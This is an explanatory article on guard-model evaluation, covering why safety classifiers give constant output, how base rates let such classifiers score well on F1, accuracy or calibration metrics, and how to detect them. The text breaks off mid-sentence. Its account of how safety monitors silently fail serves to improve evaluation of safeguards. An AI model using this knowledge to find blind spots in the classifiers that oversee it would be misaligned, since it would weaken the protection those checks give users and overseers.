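# Constant-output classifiers in AI safety evaluation: how to detect them and whether to exclude them from comparisons

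## What a constant-output classifier is and how one arises

A constant-output classifier gives the same answer whatever its input. In AI safety, the classifiers being evaluated are mostly guard models, which read a user's prompt or another model's response and label it safe or unsafe so that an application can block unsafe text. Researchers compare guard models by running them on benchmarks, which are collections of texts already labeled safe or unsafe, and reporting the scores in a table. Usually each row is a model and each column a benchmark, and some tables add conditions, such as the same model before and after compression. A cell is the entry for one model on one benchmark under one condition. A constant-output classifier can have an ordinary or even excellent score in a cell.

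Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report a clear case in *SelfGrader*. They tested a range of guards against six sets of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a language model past its safety training. One guard, QGuard, let through 0.00% of the attacks in every set, while their own system, SelfGrader, let through 2.51% on average. But QGuard also blocked every prompt in four benchmarks of harmless prompts, including school maths problems and coding exercises. Zhang and colleagues list QGuard's results for completeness but leave it out of their direct comparison. Their tables also show the opposite failure in a guard called GradientCuff, which let through every attack and every harmless prompt when protecting Qwen3.5-9B.

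Identifying a constant-output classifier requires results on both attacks and harmless prompts. Token Highlighter, another guard in the Qwen3.5-9B tables, let through every attack, as GradientCuff did, so the attack results alone don't distinguish the two. But Token Highlighter blocked 99.18% of the harmless prompts, so its labels do depend on the input, although nearly all of them are wrong.

### From two token scores to a label

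Most guard models are language models that write their label as a word. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to read a safety policy, a conversation and an instruction, then write "safe" or "unsafe". Each word is a single token, the unit of text a model reads and writes, so the probability of the first token serves as a score. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) still describes this as the standard design.

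Before a language model writes a token, it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Write $z_s$ for the logit of "safe" and $z_u$ for the logit of "unsafe". Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, turn the two into a probability:

$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_u}}{e^{z_s} + e^{z_u}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}, \qquad m = z_u - z_s.$$

The second form is a rearrangement of theirs, and it shows that $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ depends only on the difference $m$, the decision margin. The guard's label is "unsafe" when $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ reaches a threshold $\tau$, or equivalently when $m$ reaches $\ln(\tau/(1-\tau))$. At the usual $\tau = 0.5$, the threshold for $m$ is zero.

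The table below is a constructed example with five prompts and four imaginary guards.

| Prompt | Benchmark label | Working guard: $z_s$, $z_u$ | Working guard: margin | Constant margin | Constant label | Nearly constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I bake rye bread? | safe | 9.0, 3.0 | −6.0 | +2.0 | +6.0 | −3.0 |
| How do I kill a Python process? | safe | 7.0, 5.5 | −1.5 | +2.0 | +10.5 | −3.0 |
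| When did states ban chemical weapons? | safe | 7.5, 5.0 | −2.5 | +2.0 | +9.5 | −3.0 |
| Write a threat to send to my neighbour | unsafe | 5.0, 6.0 | +1.0 | +2.0 | +13.0 | −3.0 |
| Tell me how to build a pipe bomb | unsafe | 3.0, 8.0 | +5.0 | +2.0 | +17.0 | +0.4 |

The working guard classifies all five prompts correctly with the threshold at zero. Two of the five are unsafe, so the base rate, written $\pi$, is 0.4.

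The base rate of unsafe texts in a real dataset can be as high as 1. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) combines four datasets into a benchmark of 79,331 texts, 54.7% of them unsafe. Three of the four datasets contain only unsafe texts. On one of these, HarmBench, which has 103 texts, the guard model WildGuard catches a 1.0000 share of the unsafe texts. A guard that blocked everything would also score 1.0000. WildGuard's other results show that it does distinguish safe texts from unsafe ones, but this can't be determined from its HarmBench result.

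### Four cases

A result is degenerate when the classifier's output does not depend on the input. But people use "constant" loosely for several situations that need different remedies.

The purest case is the constant-margin classifier, whose margin in the table is +2.0 on every prompt. It labels all five prompts unsafe at a threshold of zero and all five safe at a threshold of three, and no threshold gives them different labels. Its logits can still vary between prompts. For example, logits of 1 and 3 on one prompt and 4 and 6 on the next give the same margin.

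A constant-label classifier gives every input the same label at its current threshold, but its margins vary. The example in the table is the working guard with 12 added to every margin. It flags everything at a threshold of zero, but classifies every prompt correctly at any threshold between 10.5 and 13. The comparison in *Iris Content Guard* (2026) uses a rule that distinguishes this guard from a constant-margin one. For each guard, it takes the lowest threshold that flags no more than 5% of the safe items, keeping items with tied scores together. The table has only three safe prompts, so a guard can't flag any of them. The constant-label guard's threshold therefore rises to just above 10.5, and the guard catches both unsafe prompts. The constant-margin guard gives all five prompts the same margin, so it must flag all or none, and under this rule it flags none. Choosing a threshold on the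 same items used for scoring does inflate a guard's results, though perhaps not by much. When *Iris Content Guard* repeated the comparison with cross-validation, choosing the threshold on some conversations and scoring on others, no guard's catch rate at the 5% limit moved by more than 1.2 points.

QGuard probably belongs here. Its developers, Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2025), ask a small language model 35 yes/no questions about each prompt, combine the "yes" probabilities into a risk score, and fit the threshold separately to each dataset. In their tests, the scores vary and rank prompts well, with an area under the ROC curve (AUC; 0.5 is chance and 1 a perfect ranking) of 0.96 on one dataset and 0.89 on another. A threshold below every score in the new data would produce exactly the row of zeros and hundreds that Zhang and colleagues reported. They instead think the questions make the guard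 too conservative. They published labels but no scores, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

Nearly constant output is more common than either. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) ran ten guards on 1,445 prompts. One of them, a community release of LlamaGuard-7B, passed 99.4% of the 510 harmless prompts and caught 4.5% of the 935 harmful ones. It flagged harmful prompts at a higher rate than harmless ones, so its output carries some information about the input, but it rarely flagged anything. A lower threshold might have caught many more harmful prompts, but Young read the labels from generated text, so there are no margins to check. There is also no natural line between a nearly constant guard and one that is merely weak.

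Finally, a guard may produce output that can't be read as a verdict. Young found two guards that sometimes answered the harmful request instead of classifying it, Nemotron-Safety-8B in 13.6% of responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. Coverage is the share of outputs from which the scoring code can read a verdict. Low coverage can go unremarked. The Granite model caught 49.9% of the harmful prompts and let through 12.5%, which apparently leaves 37.6% without a verdict. How such outputs affect the cell depends on the scoring code. Young's accuracy figures count them as errors, while Harsh and colleagues drop error outputs, so a guard that broke on its hardest inputs would not be penalized.

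### Faults in the evaluation

A perfectly good guard can produce any of the four, because a lot of code sits between the benchmark and the table.

Truncation is the easiest cause to understand. Llama Guard's input contains the policy, then the conversation, then the instruction to answer. If the policy takes 600 tokens and the code keeps only the first 512 tokens of the input, the user's prompt is cut off and every input is identical. Because the model's weights are fixed, identical inputs produce identical logits, so the margin is exactly constant. Truncation also removes the instruction to answer, so code that reads the generated text instead of the logits may find no verdict. If the policy is just under 512 tokens, the first few words of each prompt remain and the output is nearly constant.

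A template is the fixed wording that surrounds the text under review. If the code never fills the slot for the user's prompt, the margin is constant, as it is with truncation. A more likely mistake is to use another model's wording, which does little damage to some guards. Young ran five guards with seven templates each. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy stayed within one percentage point throughout, and LlamaGuard-3-1B did best with a template written for ShieldGemma. But ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, and Nemotron-Safety-8B gave unreadable output 13–21% of the time. A wrong template therefore tends to give weak, nearly constant or unreadable output, depending on the guard.

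A classifier's output can also be constant because the code scores verdict tokens that the model never uses at that position. Qwen3Guard's answer begins "Safety: Safe" or "Safety: Unsafe", so its first token is the same on every input. At the first position, the code compares two tokens that never appear there, and the margin between them is likely to be nearly constant. The scores are informative when read at the verdict's position. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.897 for Qwen3Guard on one of its two tasks, using the probability of the verdict token. Wang and Li therefore go too far when they conclude that Qwen3Guard's token scores are no use for setting a threshold. A missing capital letter or leading space can also make the margin nearly constant, since "Safe" and "safe" are usually different tokens.

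This fault can also yield an exactly constant margin. Much serving software returns only the few most probable tokens. If neither verdict token is among them and the code fills in the same low value for both, the margin is zero on every input. The label then depends on how the decision rule treats a score equal to the threshold. Wang and Li's rule flags a text when its probability is at or above the threshold, so with a threshold of 0.5 it would label every input unsafe. The rule in *SelfGrader* blocks only when the score exceeds the threshold, so it would label every input safe.

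Parsers, the code that extracts a label from generated text, can also produce constant labels. One that searches for "safe" before "unsafe" will find "safe" inside "unsafe" and report a constant label even when the guard works. One that returns a default label when it finds no verdict turns unreadable output into a constant label, and changing the threshold cannot fix this because the default label is not computed from a margin. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026), a study of how far social bias can be traced to particular attention heads in a language model, reports this kind of error in an earlier version of its own analysis, which scored unclassifiable responses as "not unfair" and so counted broken output as a reduction in bias. In one experimental condition, 34 of 100 responses were broken, mostly by repeated words, compared with none in the baseline. When the researchers dropped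 the broken responses, the apparent reduction in bias disappeared.

A parser that reads a model's answer correctly must still map it to safe or unsafe. Qwen Guard has a third label, "controversial". Harsh and colleagues count it as unsafe, which gives the model a recall (the share of unsafe texts caught) of 83.97% and first place among their 14 guards. Counting it as safe would give 46.75% and tenth place. If the model had answered "controversial" to every text, this choice would have determined whether it was recorded as always answering "unsafe" or always answering "safe".

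Rounding can also make scores constant, and is harder to notice. A new threshold would repair the constant-label guard in the table, whose margins run from 6 to 17. But its probabilities are all about 0.9975 or higher, so a results file with two decimal places records 1.00 for all five prompts. The file then shows a constant-margin classifier, which no new threshold can repair. Low-precision arithmetic has a similar effect. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that Young used for loading the models, neighbouring values just below 1 are 1/256 apart, so the first prompt's probability becomes 0.996 and the other four become exactly 1. Saving the logits instead of the probabilities avoids most of this, though a guard will still appear constant if its margins differ by less than the format's step.

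### Faults in the model

Sometimes the evaluation is sound and the guard really has stopped responding to its input. Training can do this. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the training examples are unsafe and the model has lost, or never acquired, any use of the text. Training can still lower the loss by adjusting the one probability $p$ that the model assigns to everything. The average loss is

$$-q \ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p),$$

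which is smallest at $p = q$. The margin therefore settles at $\ln(q/(1-q))$. If one example in ten is unsafe, that is −2.2, and every input comes out "safe". In practice some trace of the input usually survives, so collapse onto one class gives nearly constant margins more often than exactly constant ones. Training on a single class works differently: it pushes all the margins in one direction, and their order may outlast the push, which leaves a constant label that a new threshold could repair.

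Later changes to a model can have the same result. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) reports that a model whose weights take only three values gave a constant label on three language-understanding tests, with accuracies that looked strong. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Geometry Collapses* that after fine-tuning on harmless data, every output of the guard model Granite Guardian was ambiguous, which is the unreadable case.

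The other cause is using a classifier on inputs far from its training data. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports tests of detectors for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI agent will read. One detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages but 66.9% of the JSON-formatted tool outputs in an agent benchmark called τ-bench, although none of those outputs contained any instructions. Across all the detectors, the false-alarm rate on harmless tool outputs ranged from 0% to over 90%, and a detector's rate on ordinary text did not predict its rate on tool outputs. A detector at the upper end of that range gives nearly all tool outputs the same label but may behave normally on other inputs. Whether a classifier is constant therefore depends on the benchmark as well as the model, so a normal result on one benchmark is weak evidence about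 another.

Unfamiliar inputs can also push every score below the threshold. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) reports a test of Granite HAP, a toxicity classifier, on 1,736 prompt-response pairs from AI biology assistants. Some of the questions were benign, and others had answers that could also be used to do harm. At the thresholds the researchers had selected, the classifier intervened on none of the pairs, so its label was constant. Its scores also did not distinguish the two kinds of answer, so another threshold would probably not help much. Politely worded biology may contain nothing that a toxicity classifier detects. Truncation may also explain the result, because the model accepts only 512 tokens and 1,042 of the pairs were cut off at that limit. No matched set of answers was free of truncation, and the researchers conclude that their data cannot separate the two explanations.

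## How the base rate fixes the score

When a classifier gives every item the same label, its score on a given metric depends only on the benchmark's base rate, so anyone who knows the base rate can calculate the score without running the classifier. This score is the floor for that classifier, benchmark and metric, and it is sometimes high enough to be mistaken for a good result.

### Metrics computed from labels

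Suppose a benchmark has $N$ items, of which $\pi N$ are unsafe, and "unsafe" is the positive label. Most metrics use four counts: unsafe items flagged (true positives, TP), safe items flagged (false positives, FP), safe items passed (true negatives, TN) and unsafe items passed (false negatives, FN). A classifier that always answers "unsafe" has $TP = \pi N$, $FP = (1-\pi)N$ and $TN = FN = 0$.

Accuracy, the share of correct labels, is then $\pi$. Recall, $TP/(TP+FN)$, is 1 because the classifier misses nothing. Precision, the share of flagged items that really are unsafe, is $TP/(TP+FP) = \pi$. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

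$$F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN} = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}.$$

F1 doesn't count true negatives, so blocking every safe item lowers it only by adding false positives. When most of the benchmark is unsafe, few false positives are possible.

Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one with "unsafe" as the positive label and one with "safe". The always-unsafe classifier never identifies a safe item, so the second score is zero and the average is $\pi/(1+\pi)$. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, the share of safe items that the classifier passes. Here that is $(1+0)/2 = 0.5$ at any base rate. The Matthews coefficient is a correlation between the benchmark's labels and the classifier's:

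$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

With TN and FN both zero this is 0/0, and software usually returns 0.

A classifier that always answers "safe" has an accuracy of $1-\pi$, a macro F1 of $(1-\pi)/(2-\pi)$ and a balanced accuracy of 0.5, and its Matthews coefficient is again 0/0. Its F1 is 0 however many items are unsafe. On a benchmark that is half unsafe, always answering "unsafe" gets an F1 of 0.67 and always answering "safe" gets 0, although the two classifiers are equally uninformative. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2026) reports that DeepWukong, a tool for finding security flaws in code, labeled every sample safe and got an accuracy of 47.9% and an F1 of 0 on the older set of samples.

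### Metrics computed from margins and probabilities

Everything so far depends only on labels, so a constant-label classifier gets the same scores as a constant-margin one. Ranking metrics can separate them. AUROC (the AUC of the previous examples) is the probability that a random unsafe item has a higher margin than a random safe item, with half credit for ties:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(m_{\text{unsafe}} > m_{\text{safe}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(m_{\text{unsafe}} = m_{\text{safe}}).$$

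A constant-margin classifier has an AUROC of 0.5 because every comparison between an unsafe prompt and a safe one is a tie. The constant-label guard in the five-prompt example has an accuracy of 0.4 and a balanced accuracy of 0.5, but its AUROC is 1 because both unsafe prompts have higher margins than all three safe ones.

Code that mishandles ties can give a constant-margin classifier almost any AUROC. If the code counts ties as wins, the AUROC is 1, and if it counts only strict wins, the AUROC is 0. Some homemade code sorts the items by score and goes through them one at a time, so the result depends on their order in the data file. If all the unsafe items come first in the file, the AUROC can be 1.

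Average precision sums the precision at each threshold, weighted by the gain in recall. With a constant margin, the only step is from flagging nothing to flagging everything. Precision is $\pi$ when everything is flagged, so average precision is also $\pi$. A common shortcut is to draw a straight line from the conventional start (recall 0, precision 1) to the point where everything is flagged (recall 1, precision $\pi$) and measure the area under it. That gives $(1+\pi)/2$, or 0.55 on a benchmark where one item in ten is unsafe.

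Expected calibration error (ECE) measures whether probabilities match frequencies. It groups predictions into bins $B_b$ and averages the gap between the mean predicted probability and the share of items that are unsafe:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{|B_b|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{freq}(B_b) - \text{conf}(B_b)\bigr|.$$

A constant probability $c$ puts every item in one bin, so the calibration error is $|\pi - c|$, where $\pi$ is the benchmark's share of unsafe items. The error is zero when $c = \pi$. A guard that stops using its input during training learns to output the share of unsafe examples in its training data, so it will look perfectly calibrated on a benchmark with the same share.

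| Metric and classifier | Formula | π = 0.1 | π = 0.5 | π = 0.9 | π = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, always unsafe | $\pi$ | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy, always safe | $1-\pi$ | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| F1, always unsafe | $2\pi/(1+\pi)$ | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| F1, always safe | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Macro F1, always unsafe | $\pi/(1+\pi)$ | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
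| Macro F1, always safe | $(1-\pi)/(2-\pi)$ | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Balanced accuracy, either | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | undefined |
| Matthews coefficient, either | 0/0 | usually 0 | usually 0 | usually 0 | usually 0 |
| AUROC, constant margin | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | undefined |
| Average precision, constant margin | $\pi$ | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| ECE, constant probability of 0.5 | $\lvert\pi-0.5\rvert$ | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
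| ECE, constant probability equal to $\pi$ | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The last column depends partly on the software used. With no safe items, specificity is undefined, and so is balanced accuracy. Some code averages only over the classes present, which gives a balanced accuracy of 1 and raises macro F1 from 0.50 to 1.

By these formulas, a guard that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 0.95 when $\pi$ is 0.9, although it lets no safe content through. This contradicts the common reading, found in the guard-model benchmark *TRACE* (2026), that a high F1 is a sign that a guard blocks unsafe content while letting safe content through. *TRACE* also reports the false-positive rate, which would be 100% for an always-unsafe guard. Such a guard's F1 is considerable at ordinary base rates too. On Harsh and colleagues' combined benchmark, which is 54.7% unsafe, it would get an F1 of 0.71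 and a recall of 100%, well above the 83.97% recall that put Qwen Guard first.

### Benchmarks with only one kind of item

Many safety benchmarks contain only harmful prompts, so the base rate $\pi$ is 1. With no safe prompts to flag by mistake, any guard that flags something has a precision of 1. Accuracy equals recall, and every usable metric improves as the guard flags more prompts. An always-unsafe guard therefore gets a perfect score, and a guard that can tell harmful prompts from safe ones can at best match it. On a benchmark of only benign prompts, where $\pi = 0$, the always-unsafe guard has an accuracy of 0 and a false-positive rate of 100%, while an always-safe guard gets a perfect score.

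Averaging accuracy across attack sets and harmless sets doesn't solve the problem, because the proportion of attack sets then acts as the base rate. QGuard, which blocked everything, would average 60% over Zhang and colleagues' six attack sets and four harmless ones. With eight attack sets and two harmless ones, it would average 80%.

### The R-Judge audit

F1 can hide the problem even when a benchmark has nearly equal numbers of safe and unsafe items. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) audited four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. It tested whether a developer choosing a model could use one benchmark's score in place of another's, running the official code on up to 22 models released in 2024–25. In one of the benchmarks, R-Judge, a model reads stored records of an agent's actions and judges whether they are unsafe.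 R-Judge's headline metric is F1.

R-Judge's current release has 571 records, 301 unsafe and 270 benign, so $\pi$ is 0.527 and always answering "unsafe" gives an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid output did worse, with F1 scores between 0.30 and 0.57. Wang and colleagues also give specificity and balanced accuracy for 18 of the models. From those two figures it is possible to work out recall, and then F1, to within rounding:

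| Classifier | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | Recall (derived) | F1 (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always unsafe | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Always safe | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

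Llama-3.1-8B and o3-mini both have an F1 of about 0.70, but their balanced accuracies differ by 24 points. Llama flags nearly everything, including 96% of the benign records, while o3-mini flags only 3% of the benign records and catches a little over half of the unsafe ones. Across the 18 models, balanced accuracy ranges from 0.51 for Claude-3-Haiku to 0.85 for DeepSeek-V3.

Wang and colleagues describe all five models below the floor as discriminating between safe and unsafe records. This description fits GPT-4.1-nano, which flags 39% of the unsafe records and 21% of the benign ones but still scores 0.2 below a classifier that gives every record the same label. The description is generous to Claude-3-Haiku, which seems to be one of the five. That model flags about 62% of the unsafe records and 60% of the benign ones, a gap that could be chance in a sample of this size. Its output varies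 but may be no more informative than constant output.

The choice of metric also affects the conclusions drawn from the scores. Across 20 models, the rank correlation between R-Judge results and MMLU, a general-knowledge test, is +0.76 with F1, +0.71 with balanced accuracy and only +0.16 with specificity. Specificity alone doesn't solve the problem, because a model that labels everything safe gets a perfect 1.

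The audit also found that three benchmarks with broad coverage, R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama-3.1-8B ranked first on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt as safe, so an agent incapable of doing anything would get a perfect score, much like a guard that labels every input unsafe and is tested only on harmful prompts. R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety appeared to trade off over seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation over all 18 was +0.02. After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found no detectable link between the three safety scores and success at ordinary tasks. AgentHarm did correlate at +0.72 with a separate jailbreak test, but both measure compliance with harmful requests.

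The audit ran each model only once per benchmark and dropped Qwen3-32B from R-Judge because 21% of its answers were unreadable. The models are now old, and newer ones may all score above the floor. The weakness of F1 was already known, and Wang and colleagues credit a 2014 paper by Lipton, Elkan and Narayanaswamy. But the floor of 0.690 has no sampling error, because it follows from the labels alone. The five models score at least 0.12 below it, and the largest standard error for any model's F1 is 0.03. By the same standard, o3-mini's lead of 0.012 over the floor is too small to mean much.

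### Constant controls for probability scores

Constant classifiers can also do well on metrics computed from predicted probabilities. Weng, Li and Martin (2026) included them as controls in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*. They asked seven vision-language models whether each input was unsafe, using 15 wordings of the question, and took the probability from the first token of the answer. The test sets were UnsafeBench (2,037 items, 38.1% unsafe) and HoliSafe-Bench (4,031 items, 43.0% unsafe).

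They used three constants: 0.5, the 0.403 share of unsafe items in UnsafeBench's training data, and the base rate of each test set, which nobody would know in advance. Besides ECE, they report negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average of $-\ln$ of the probability given to the correct label. Lower is better on both. For a constant $c$, NLL has the same form as the training loss of a guard that ignores its input, so it is smallest at $c = \pi$. The model rows below are averages over the seven models, and the calibrated versions use a correction fitted on UnsafeBench's training labels.

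| Predictor | UnsafeBench NLL | UnsafeBench ECE | HoliSafe NLL | HoliSafe ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.119 | 0.693 | 0.070 |
| Constant 0.403 | 0.666 | 0.022 | 0.685 | 0.026 |
| Constant at the test base rate | 0.665 | 0.000 | 0.683 | 0.000 |
| Mean of 15 wordings | 0.624 | 0.109 | 0.743 | 0.163 |
| Mean of 15 wordings, calibrated | 0.566 | 0.049 | 0.651 | 0.097 |
| One selected wording, calibrated | 0.546 | 0.042 | 0.680 | 0.133 |

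The constant 0.403 has a lower ECE than every model row on both benchmarks. Yet the uncalibrated mean has an average AUROC of 0.731, compared with 0.5 for any constant, so the models' outputs do contain some information about the images, which ECE doesn't measure.

NLL does reward it, but also heavily penalizes confident mistakes, and the models made many. With a typical wording, their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 17.5 to 33.7 percentage points, and their NLL was worse than that of a constant 0.5 in all 14 combinations of model and benchmark. Even the best wording, chosen with the test labels, was worse than 0.5 in eight of them. Choosing a wording by NLL can also select one that ranks inputs worse than chance. Weng and colleagues found that for two models, the wording with the lowest training NLL had AUROCs of 0.432 and 0.366. It made more errors than a typical wording, but less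 confident ones.

These were general models without any safety-specific training, so a purpose-built guard may well do better. The constant 0.403 also had a low ECE because the test sets' base rates happen to be close to it. On traffic where 5% of inputs are unsafe, its ECE would be about 0.35.

### Paired benchmarks

Researchers who test whether models can find security vulnerabilities in code changed the benchmark as well as the metric. They pair a vulnerable function with its repaired version, which may differ by only a few tokens. A model gets credit for a pair only if it flags the vulnerable version and clears the repaired one. A constant classifier gets exactly one function in each pair right, so its accuracy is 50% and its pair score is zero.

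PrimeVul, the benchmark from *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024), introduced this test. In *Vul-RAG* (2024), Du, Feng and colleagues built another set of pairs from the Linux kernel and included a constant classifier in their results. Calling every function vulnerable gave an F1 of 0.67, higher than any of the four existing tools they tested, but a pair score of 0.00. LineVul, a trained detector, had an F1 of 0.64 and a pair score of 0.02. It had earlier reached an accuracy of 0.99 on the BigVul benchmark, but only 5.78% of BigVul's functions are vulnerable, so always answering "safe" would score 0.94. Du and colleagues' own system had the best pair score, 0.21, but its precision and recall were both 0.61, so its F1 was lower than the constant's.

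Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, worked out what to expect from any classifier that ignores which version it is reading. Suppose it flags each function independently with probability $p$. The four possible outcomes for a pair are then:

- both flagged, with probability $p^2$
- both cleared, with probability $(1-p)^2$
- correct, with probability $p(1-p)$
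- reversed (the repaired version flagged and the vulnerable one cleared), also with probability $p(1-p)$.

A classifier that flags functions at random with probability $p$ is always-unsafe when $p = 1$ and always-safe when $p = 0$. Half of the functions are vulnerable, so precision is 0.5 and recall is $p$, which makes F1 equal to $2p/(1+2p)$. F1 therefore rises with the flag rate even though the flags are unrelated to whether a function is vulnerable.

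Real models follow this pattern closely. Cichoń and Dmitruk ran seven models on six sets of pairs. Over the 42 combinations, F1 had a rank correlation of +0.86 with the share of pairs in which a model flagged both versions, and +0.16 with the share of pairs it got right, with an interval that included zero. In a larger test on 1,000 pairs, the security-tuned model DeepHat-V1-7B flagged both versions in 99.3% of pairs and got an F1 of 0.667. grok-4.3 got the same F1, although it got 25.4% of the pairs right and DeepHat got 0.5% right.

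The pair score has its own weakness, because a coin flip ($p = 0.5$) gets 25% of pairs right, a higher score than 65 of the 68 models in that test. *Revisiting Vul-RAG* (2026), which repeated Du and colleagues' work with newer open models, reports a best pair score of 0.29, only four points above the coin flip. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the share of reversed pairs from the share of correct ones. This net score has an expected value of zero for both a constant output and a coin flip. It also changes how real models rank. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model got more pairs right than Claude Opus 4.8 (20.7% to 17.7%) but reversed 11.2% of pairs to Opus's 1.9%, so Opus has the higher net score, 0.158 to 0.095. For 37 of the 68 models, the interval around the net score included zero.

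### What each alternative gives up

Balanced accuracy gives both constant classifiers 0.5, but it also hides which way a classifier fails. Zibaeirad and Vieira tested models on 417 pairs of vulnerable and repaired Linux code. On the pairs from before 2025, DeepSeek-R1 caught 97.4% of the vulnerable samples and cleared 2.6% of the repaired ones, while GPT-4.1-mini caught 6.9% and cleared 92.4%. Their balanced accuracies were 50.0% and 49.6%, although DeepSeek-R1 would give users many false alarms and GPT-4.1-mini would miss nearly every vulnerability. To show this difference, Zibaeirad and Vieira report recall minus specificity, which was +94.8 points for DeepSeek-R1 and −85.5 for GPT-4.1-mini. That number isn't useful alone, because a perfect classifier and a coin flip both get zero, but recall and specificity can be calculated exactly from it and balanced accuracy.

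Balanced accuracy also doesn't account for how often unsafe items occur in practice. A guard with recall and specificity of 0.9 has a balanced accuracy of 0.9 on any benchmark. But if one prompt in a hundred is unsafe, only about 8% of its flags are correct. The Matthews coefficient does depend on the base rate, and falls from 0.80 on a balanced benchmark to 0.26 on this one, so Matthews coefficients from benchmarks with different base rates aren't comparable.

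AUROC requires margins, which many evaluations don't save, and it ignores the threshold. A guard that blocks every prompt can therefore have an AUROC of 1, which is useful to users who can move the threshold but misleading if they will deploy the guard as it is. For probabilities, one alternative is the percentage improvement in NLL over always predicting the base rate. No constant prediction can score above zero on this measure, but an informative model can score below zero if it is overconfident. The mean of 15 wordings, for example, scores −8.5% on HoliSafe-Bench.

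Paired designs take the most work to build and test something narrower. A model that finds obvious flaws may still miss a one-line repair, and some functions can't be judged without seeing the code that calls them. Scores are low and close together, so with 200 pairs a difference of 0.03 between two models is within the noise. Pairs also don't rule out every shortcut. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's data, the repaired version is longer in 87.5% of pairs, so a rule that picks the shorter of the two as vulnerable would usually be right without analyzing what the code does.

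The easiest alternative is to keep F1 and report the false-positive rate beside it. *Iris Content Guard* does this because the guards it compares flag different shares of safe items at their default settings. Its own guard has an F1 of 88.8% on user requests and flags 11.6% of the safe ones, whereas a guard that always answers "unsafe" would flag 100%. The drawback is that a leaderboard no longer has a single number to sort by, and someone has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each attack caught.

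## How to detect a constant-output classifier

The evidence available about a suspicious cell depends on what the evaluation saved. Margins give the most direct evidence, and labels give less. A reader who has just the published score can only compare it with the floor. These checks show whether a result looks constant, but finding out why usually requires running the guard again.

### When the margins are available

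Detection starts with the range of the margins, their standard deviation and the number of distinct values. For the constant-margin guard in the five-prompt example, these are 0, 0 and 1. The constant-label guard has a range of 11 and five distinct values, so a new threshold may fix it. The range alone can mislead because one unusual prompt can account for all of it. If a guard gave 499 prompts a margin of −3.0 and one prompt +0.4, the range would be 3.4 but the standard deviation only 0.15. Software can return a tiny nonzero standard deviation for identical margins because it rounds the mean. The number of distinct values is therefore the safest test of an exactly constant margin.

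Margins can vary with something unrelated to safety, such as prompt length. If they take many distinct values but their AUROC is near 0.5, the guard responds to something in the input, but not to what the benchmark labels describe.

A low count of distinct values may also come from rounding. The gap between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers grows with their size. *FoAViS* (2026), a study of a vision system that learns where to look, gives the gap as $2^{e-7}$ for numbers between $2^e$ and $2^{e+1}$. Between 8 and 16, $e$ is 3 and the gap is 0.0625. If both verdict logits fall in that range, every margin is a multiple of 0.0625, and prompts whose true margins differ by 0.03 can have the same computed margin.

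Brett (2026), in *Geometric Properties of the Voronoi Tessellation in Latent Semantic Manifolds*, measured how much detail this removes. He took the gap between the two highest logits at 256,577 positions in a body of text, using the model Qwen3.5-4B-Base. In bfloat16 the gaps had only 223 distinct values. The loss came from the model's last step, which multiplies the final hidden state (the list of numbers the model has computed for that position) by a matrix to produce the logits. Brett repeated only that multiplication in float32, a 32-bit format, and got 238,399 distinct values. For a guard, the calculation needs just two rows of the matrix, $w_u$ for "unsafe" and $w_s$ for "safe". In a model whose logits come straight from this multiplication, the margin for a hidden state $h$ is

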